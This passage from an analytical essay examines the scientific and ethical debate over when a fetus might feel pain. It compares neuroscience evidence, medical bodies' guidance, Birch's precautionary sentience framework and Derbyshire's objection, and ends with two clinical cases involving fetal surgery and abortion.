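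They also doubt that facial expressions are a good guide to pain at this age. A grimace is a signal to a caregiver, and a fetus gains nothing from a grimace nobody can see. Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues also found in *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* (2017) that facial expressions and brain activity can fail to match in newborns under stress.

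Van der Vaart's result shows that the youngest babies' nervous systems respond differently to a cut and a click. A nervous system could do this without any experience, so the result does not show that these babies feel pain, but it does remove one reason for thinking that they feel nothing. Every baby in the two Oxford studies was at least 28 weeks old when tested, so the studies provide little evidence about a fetus of 20 weeks, and even less about one of 12. They also do not explain the college's choice of 28 weeks, because if telling a lance from a touch were the test for pain, the facial evidence would support a threshold of 33 weeks.

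Researchers have recently begun to study fetal facial expressions. Thill describes a study by Bernardes and colleagues of 13 fetuses, between 28 and 33 weeks, that received an anaesthetic injection in the thigh before surgery. The presence of five or more of seven facial movements distinguished the injection from rest and from a startling sound. The same group reported five of the seven movements in a single fetus at 23 weeks. Fitzgerald objects that the 23-week case included no harmless touch for comparison, and that fetuses make the same faces spontaneously. Some of Fitzgerald's evidence for these spontaneous expressions comes from Nadja Reissland, who nevertheless believes that fetuses feel pain later in pregnancy.

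### Pain relief for babies of the same age

Thill's paradox concerns the question Ward Platt asked in 2011 of why staff treat a baby born at 23 weeks for pain when several medical bodies attribute similar responses in a fetus of that age to reflexes. Like Ward Platt, Thill sees no noticeable change in these responses at about 24 weeks. If pain began when fibres from the thalamus reach the cortex, one might expect a change.

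The comparison fairly challenges anyone who is certain that the baby feels pain and the fetus does not, but it does not show which of the two beliefs is wrong. Doctors have other reasons to give a premature baby painkillers, since early painful procedures can alter its later sensitivity to pain and its cognition. If lower parts of the nervous system produced the signs both before and after pain began, one would also expect no visible change at 24 weeks. The comparison applies only to ages at which babies can survive outside the womb.

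Thill's argument for earlier ages depends on the subplate, and repeats Derbyshire and Bockmann's suggestion that the subplate's connections at 12 weeks may be equivalent to later connections in the cortex. Thill dates the arrival of sensory fibres at the thalamus to 7 or 8 weeks, about half the age that Dominsky and Solt give. If the earlier date is right, a signal from the skin might have a route to the subplate at 12 weeks. But Thill acknowledges that, for ethical and technical reasons, researchers have not tested how the human subplate responds to harmful stimuli.

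Mohamed and colleagues go further and think that a fetus's hormones, movements, changes in blood flow and facial expressions together amount to "proof of fetal pain in the latter half of pregnancy". They would give anaesthesia to every fetus that undergoes an invasive procedure, but admit that this would add costs and require training. They also note that no study has proved that a fetus feels no pain once it could survive outside the womb, though it is hard to imagine a study that could prove this.

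Their argument depends partly on changing the definition of pain. They recognise that fetal reactions may not meet the IASP's definition and call for one that includes the fetus. The IASP revised its wording in 2020, and each side cites the parts that support its view. Salomons and Iannetti cite its statements that pain differs from nociception and that people learn pain through experience. Thill cites its statement that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain. A broader definition could make it correct to say that the fetus is in pain, but it would still be just as uncertain whether the fetus feels anything unpleasant.

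Carlo Bellieni, a paediatrician at the University of Siena, has studied pain in newborns for twenty years. In *Denying Fetal Pain in The Second Half of Pregnancy*, he agrees with critics that nobody can claim pain at 12 to 14 weeks, but rejects a threshold of 24 weeks or later. The cortex matures gradually over years, so its development gives no single week at which pain could begin. Bellieni thinks the thalamus can produce some unpleasant feeling before the cortex matures, and puts the beginning of pain at about 20 to 22 weeks, when nerves from the body connect with the thalamus.

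Bellieni also worries that a late threshold would leave very premature babies without painkillers. This fear is understandable given the history of surgery on newborns, but it is a reason to be careful with guidelines rather than evidence about what a fetus feels. His position is a problem for the 12-week claim because he is readier than most to believe in fetal pain. But a working connection to the thalamus is no better proof of feeling than one to the subplate.

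### Current medical guidance

Medical bodies disagree more about fetal pain than about what to do in fetal surgery. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) says that science "conclusively establishes" that a fetus cannot experience pain until after at least 24 to 25 weeks. In an earlier version, ACOG wrote "until after viability", which Bockmann criticised in the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *The ACOG Should Reconsider Fetal Pain*. Viability was an odd milestone for pain because it depends partly on the quality of intensive care.

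The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, the main US body for specialists in high-risk pregnancy, gives its view in *Consult Series 59* (2021). Dominsky and Solt say the society considers pain unlikely at the ages when many procedures take place, but the society itself uses the word "unable". The anaesthetists' consensus, also from 2021, comes from committees of the American Society of Anesthesiologists and a network of North American fetal surgery centres.

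| Body | Can the fetus feel pain? | Drugs for the fetus |
|---|---|---|
| ACOG | Not until after at least 24 to 25 weeks | May be appropriate in fetal surgery, for reasons other than pain |
| Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine | Not at the ages when procedures usually take place | Suggests opioids in invasive fetal surgery; recommends against pain relief for the fetus at abortion |
| RCOG | Unlikely before 28 weeks | Sees no basis for pain relief before abortion in the first or second trimester to prevent fetal pain |
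| Anaesthetists' consensus | Leaves the possibility open | Recommends anaesthesia in all invasive procedures on the fetus |

Thill quotes the anaesthetists as aiming to reduce stress responses and movement and to "blunt any perception of pain". The word "any" lets them recommend the drugs without deciding whether the fetus feels pain. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine makes a similar recommendation for surgery, but denies that the fetus feels pain. It wants to reduce harmful stress responses, avoid long-term effects and keep the fetus still. It advises against pain relief for the fetus at abortion, citing risk to the woman and a lack of evidence that the fetus benefits. The society grades its recommendation on abortion as strong and the one on surgery as weak, though it rates the evidence for both as low quality.

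In October 2026, Dominsky and Solt argued that doctors should separate these reasons. Only the prevention of suffering depends on whether the fetus is conscious. They find that the subplate is active from about 20 weeks, which counts against a simple rule that pain requires a mature cortex. But nobody has shown that the subplate or thalamus is sufficient for conscious pain. They call pain "biologically plausible" from 20 to 22 weeks, meaning only that the evidence does not exclude it. They give little weight to Derbyshire's change of mind because it is not new evidence.

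Dominsky and Solt take no position on abortion. In abortion, the case for giving the fetus a painkiller rests almost entirely on the possibility that it can suffer, because the other reasons for giving one largely do not apply.

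## Birch's 2024 precautionary proposal and Derbyshire's 2026 objection

A doctor deciding whether to give a fetus a painkiller cannot wait for researchers to agree on whether it can suffer. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes a way to make such decisions despite the disagreement. The first step, which he restated in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), is to ask whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

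A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting that being. The evidence must also be rich enough to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. An investigation priority is a being that does not meet both conditions, but further research might plausibly make it a candidate.

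Birch thinks it negligent to make decisions that might cause a candidate to suffer without considering precautions. But the status does not settle which precautions to take, if any. That depends on whether a precaution is proportionate to the risk, which Birch would ask a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens to judge, with experts answering their factual questions. The panel would apply four tests to each proposed measure:

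1. Permissibility in principle: could the measure ever be acceptable, given human rights law and the society's shared values?
2. Adequacy: does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible measure could?
3. Reasonable necessity: does it avoid harms and costs beyond those needed to make it adequate?
4. Consistency: does it fit with how the society treats other risks, including any new risk that the measure itself creates?

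### Two mistakes about uncertainty

Birch mainly objects to an inference in the Royal College's 2010 report, which he calls the anti-precautionary fallacy. The report noted that most pain neuroscientists believe the cortex is necessary for pain, and concluded from the missing connections to the cortex that pain "is not possible until after 24 weeks". But the majority view could be wrong, so it does not make the alternatives impossible.

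The college's report suggested answers for doctors to give patients considering an abortion before 24 weeks. If a patient asked whether the fetus would feel pain, the suggested reply began, "No, the fetus does not experience pain". A defender of the college could say it meant only that pain is impossible if the majority is right, but the suggested answers left out that condition.

Birch also rejects the opposite mistake of demanding strong precautions whenever nobody can prove that sentience is absent. Such a rule would threaten organ donation, because nobody can be certain that a brain-dead donor's spinal cord feels nothing. Scientists broadly agree that a spinal cord alone is not enough for sentience, and Birch thinks that is reason enough to go ahead with donation. He also thinks a British committee on embryo research was too cautious in 1984 when it took seriously the possibility of pain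 about 22 days after fertilisation, when an embryo has no brainstem. Birch therefore needs some positive evidence before he treats a fetus as a candidate for sentience.

### The midbrain and the 12-week line

Birch relies mainly on two neuroscientists, Jaak Panksepp and Björn Merker, who argued that the midbrain can produce basic feelings without the cortex. Merker thought it does this by modelling the body and its surroundings to guide action. Panksepp traced basic emotions to the midbrain and nearby structures. Both had published their main arguments before 2010, so Birch thinks the college should already have taken the possibility of earlier pain seriously. Dominsky and Solt mention supporting evidence from observations of newborns with severe malformations of the cortex, which some researchers interpret as signs of rudimentary feeling.

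In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch said he would give no current theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being correct. A theory can justify a debate about precautions without being likely, as long as it describes a realistic possibility.

If Merker or Panksepp is right, a fetus might become sentient once two midbrain structures start working. One is the superior colliculus, which helps direct the eyes and head towards objects. The other is the periaqueductal grey, which helps regulate defensive responses. Birch calls the dates for their development "agonizingly approximate".

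| Gestational age | Evidence about the midbrain |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks | earliest estimate of when the relevant areas might work |
| 15 weeks | a separate, later estimate |
| 16 weeks | mature layers visible in the superior colliculus |
| 18 weeks | heart slows after a needle puncture, a response that the periaqueductal grey helps regulate |
| 20 weeks | superior colliculus almost completely developed |

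Only the evidence at 18 weeks involves a response to injury. The entries for 16 and 20 weeks describe anatomy, and a structure can start working before or after it looks mature.

The 12-week figure has the weakest support. Birch attributes it to Derbyshire and Bockmann and to a 2021 paper by Anna Ciaunica and colleagues. But Derbyshire and Bockmann based it on the arrival of fibres at the subplate, which doesn't show when the midbrain begins to work. Ciaunica's group does offer evidence about the midbrain, arguing that the fetus moves as if it anticipates what will happen next. In *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero*, Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024) make a similar case and say that this anticipation first becomes evident in the second trimester. That trimester lasts more than three months, so evidence from some point within it need not apply to its first week. The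 argument from anticipation also has the same problem as Derbyshire's kestrel example, because a system may predict and correct its movements without feeling anything.

Birch's line would still have some support if the critics of the 2020 paper were right. If the subplate's early connections produce no experience, a line at 12 weeks would lose the anatomical support that Derbyshire and Bockmann gave it, but the midbrain evidence would still support one at roughly 15 to 18 weeks. The objections to the brain-scan study and to the case of Roger matter less, because Merker and Panksepp did not rely on either. Proof that pain needs a working cortex would weaken Birch's case much more, moving the line to about 24 weeks or later.

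Birch draws the line at the earliest credible estimate supported by evidence and treats the fetus as a sentience candidate from then on, without claiming that sentience begins there. This rule is reasonable because candidate status only starts a discussion of precautions, and starting it a few weeks too early does little harm. It also means that a single early estimate can determine the line, however many researchers favour a later one. Derbyshire now names about 18 weeks, and Bellieni, whose work on fetal surgery Birch cites, rejects pain at 12 to 14 weeks. Despite both views, Birch's line stays where it is as long as the estimate from Ciaunica's group remains credible.

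The line also applies to sentience in general, and a sentient fetus could feel pain only if signals of injury reached the relevant parts of its brain. The slowing of the fetal heart suggests that such signals reach the midbrain by 18 weeks. There is no comparable evidence at 12 weeks, when the abdominal skin does not yet have nerve endings.

Birch's chapter does not discuss whether the fetus is asleep, although a working midbrain might produce no feelings in a fetus that never wakes. Elsewhere in the book, he says that brain tissue grown in a laboratory would be a sentience candidate if it had a functioning brainstem that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. A 12-week fetus would probably not meet that standard, since the first electrical signs of wakefulness appear months later. Birch does not contradict himself, because he offers the standard as sufficient rather than necessary,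 but his case for the fetus is weaker than his case for such tissue would be.

### Proposals for surgery and abortion

Birch makes four proposals about fetuses, Proposals 7 to 10 in the book. Proposal 7 separates sentience from the right to abortion, and Proposal 8 sets the 12-week line. Birch argues that if the legal limit depended on when sentience begins, any evidence of earlier sentience would leave women less time to have an abortion. He also argues that most people do not think sentience is enough for a right to life, since they do not grant such a right to cows and pigs.

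Philosophers have usually argued about personhood and bodily autonomy instead. Mary Ann Warren counted sentience as only one of five traits of a person, along with reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that abortion could be permissible even if the fetus is a person. In her thought experiment, someone connects you in your sleep to an adult who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson thought you may disconnect yourself, though staying would be a great kindness.

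These arguments allow someone to accept fetal sentience and still defend abortion. They will not persuade people who think sentience confers a right to life, although Birch points out that such people should also reconsider their view of animals. The arguments also do not stop politicians from using fetal pain as an argument against abortion, as Mississippi did.

Proposal 9 is that doctors should consider giving anaesthesia and pain relief directly to the fetus whenever they operate on it for its own benefit. It is unclear how often they already do. Bellieni and colleagues reviewed published reports of fetal surgery in 2013 and found that fewer than half of the procedures included an attempt at direct pain relief. Some anaesthetists seemed to assume that enough of the mother's anaesthetic would cross the placenta. By 2021 Bellieni described anaesthesia for the fetus as widespread and accepted,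 but Birch still considers the picture "murky". Dominsky and Solt say that surgeons in the United States perform about 1,500 fetal operations a year. They describe direct opioids as typical in open surgery, while their use in blood transfusions and laser treatment varies more between centres.

Birch wants hospitals to publish this information, partly because of what happened with newborns. In 1985, Jill Lawson's premature son Jeffrey had hours of heart surgery with a paralysing drug but no anaesthetic or pain relief. He died five weeks later. Lawson discovered that this was common practice and campaigned to change it. Birch agrees with Patrick McGrath, an expert on childhood pain, that the public outcry was probably as necessary as the medical evidence.

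Birch asks clinicians in abortion care to be honest about the uncertainty (Proposal 10). If a patient asks about fetal pain, he would have them say that it is a realistic possibility after 12 weeks, that the question is very uncertain, and that painkillers are generally thought to reduce the risks in fetal surgery. He recognises that clinicians might find it hard to say this without manipulating the patient's emotions.

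The phrase "realistic possibility" could mislead a patient. British government analysts use a scale on which it means a probability of at least 40%. Birch discusses this scale and thinks 40% is too high, but gives no figure of his own for the fetus. She could reasonably take the phrase to mean something close to an even chance, and no evidence supports that for a fetus of 12 weeks. The comparison with surgery could also confuse her, because many of the benefits in surgery come from keeping the fetus still and preventing early labour.

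Birch thinks professional bodies are still avoiding this conversation. He writes that Derbyshire also sat on the college's 2022 working party, but that its review did not cite or mention the 2020 paper. The group almost certainly knew of Derbyshire's work, because the UK health department had told the college about it, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament. The working party may have rejected the paper's conclusion for good reasons, but readers could have judged those reasons better if it had addressed the paper directly.

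Birch is unsure who should set the norms for pain relief in abortion. An ordinary citizens' panel would represent the whole society, but about half its members could never face the decision themselves. He suggests combining a random sample of women with an equally large random sample of the whole population, which would give men a say but women more weight.

### Derbyshire's objection

In March 2026 Derbyshire published a journal paper, *Assessing fetal and neonatal pain*, and a blog post, *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, which both criticise precautionary arguments. Derbyshire writes that by around 18 weeks the fetus is developed enough for an immediate, less reflective kind of pain, so people can no longer easily dismiss the idea. That age is six weeks later than the earliest one in the 2020 paper, though Derbyshire does not explicitly withdraw the earlier figure.

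Derbyshire objects to the view that we should treat a being as if it can feel pain when we cannot rule that out. The post attributes this view to "some philosophers" and says it has influenced debates about fetal, animal and artificial sentience. Birch's book covers all three, but neither the post nor the paper's abstract names him.

Derbyshire argues that precaution can guide a decision only when acting is clearly more or less harmful than not acting, which is often not the case in fetal medicine. Pain relief can destabilise the patient, expose them to drugs and delay the procedure, and in fetal surgery the extra steps may increase the risk to the pregnant woman. Assuming that pain relief is safer is therefore already a moral judgement. Derbyshire adds in the paper's abstract that some interventions mainly reassure caregivers.

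Derbyshire contrasts this with surgery on newborns, where better outcomes justified anaesthesia whether or not the babies felt pain. But Birch notes that in the same case the medical bodies could have demanded proof of pain before recommending anaesthesia, and he thinks they were right not to. Both accounts are partly true, since the outcome data gave doctors a reason to act and Lawson's campaign made it harder for them to delay.

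Derbyshire has good grounds for saying that nobody has tested whether pain relief by itself improves outcomes in fetal surgery. The argument about abortion is less convincing. Derbyshire correctly observes that pain relief during an abortion can never be shown to improve the outcome for the fetus, because the fetus dies. But people also give painkillers to dying patients without expecting them to live longer. If the fetus can suffer, less suffering is the benefit, even though nobody can measure it. The risks of drug exposure and an unstable heart rate also matter less when the fetus is not going to survive. The main remaining objection to pain relief is the risk and burden for the woman, which may well be decisive.

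Birch can reply that his framework already weighs such risks. A painkiller that endangered the woman more than the risk of fetal pain could justify would fail his test of reasonable necessity or his test of consistency. When acting and not acting both carry terrible risks, he recommends looking for a "Goldilocks response", one proportionate to both. If there is none, people have to judge which risk is more serious. The view Derbyshire attacks is closer to what Birch says about patients with severe brain injuries. Birch would give these patients pain relief whenever they show signs of distress, because he thinks wrongly assuming they feel nothing is much worse than the opposite mistake. For fetuses, he asks only that doctors consider pain relief.

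Birch and Derbyshire are therefore closer than the objection suggests. Derbyshire lists "proportionality of risk" among the things a compassionate person must consider. Dominsky and Solt, who cite both, conclude that doctors should weigh the risks of each procedure separately.

Birch and Derbyshire still disagree about when to start weighing possible fetal pain against risk to the woman, and who should do it. Birch starts at 12 weeks and would involve the public in setting general norms, leaving individual treatment decisions to clinicians and patients. In the 2022 talk in Riga, Derbyshire favored leaving decisions about pain relief to those involved. They also differ on how much the possibility of suffering should count when no trial shows a benefit. More research on the fetal brain might help settle the starting age, but it could not settle how much risk a woman should bear to prevent pain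 that may not exist.

### Two illustrative cases

Suppose surgeons are about to repair the spine of a 22-week fetus with a severe form of spina bifida, in which part of the spinal cord protrudes through a gap in the backbone. The mother will be under general anaesthetic. On the 24-week view, the fetus cannot feel pain, but it is older than both Birch's threshold and the age Derbyshire now gives.

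On Birch's approach, the team would be negligent if it did not consider pain relief for the fetus. The mother's anaesthetic may partly protect the fetus, but the amount that reaches it varies. A drug that only paralyses the fetus would be inadequate because it does not relieve pain. The team could inject fentanyl into the fetus's muscle, commonly at 10 to 20 micrograms per kilogram of its estimated weight. Dominsky and Solt warn that such an injection carries a small risk of puncturing a blood vessel or slowing the heart, and in rare cases of losing the fetus. Anaesthetics also raise some concern about the developing brain, but this comes largely from animal studies and from long or repeated exposure.

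Derbyshire would first ask whether fentanyl improves the result of the operation. No trial has isolated its effect, but it can reduce the stress response, and surgeons need the fetus to be stable and still. Birch's and Derbyshire's approaches would both probably support the injection unless it posed a particular danger, and neither would require settling whether the fetus feels pain.

Suppose a woman having a surgical abortion at 16 weeks asks whether the fetus will feel it. On Birch's approach, the fetus is a sentience candidate, but this gives nobody a reason to refuse the abortion. Her doctor should not promise that the fetus will feel nothing. An accurate answer would be that some scientists think a simple form of pain is possible at this age, most pain scientists doubt it, and nobody has direct evidence either way.

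Whether to offer pain relief is harder to decide. Injecting the fetus would make the procedure longer and more complicated for the woman, adding risk without benefiting her health. Giving her remifentanil, an opioid that quickly crosses the placenta, might avoid the injection, but her breathing and circulation would need careful monitoring. A panel applying Birch's tests could reasonably decide against both methods, or allow pain relief only at the woman's request.

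A 16-week fetus is younger than the age at which Derbyshire thinks pain becomes hard to dismiss, and the drug would not improve any outcome, so he would probably see no medical reason to give it. The 2022 talk does leave room for the woman and her doctors to decide otherwise. According to the Pro-Life APPG, Bockmann was the author who wanted pain relief to be standard in second-trimester abortions, so he would presumably offer it at 16 weeks, although he thought the case was stronger after 18 weeks.
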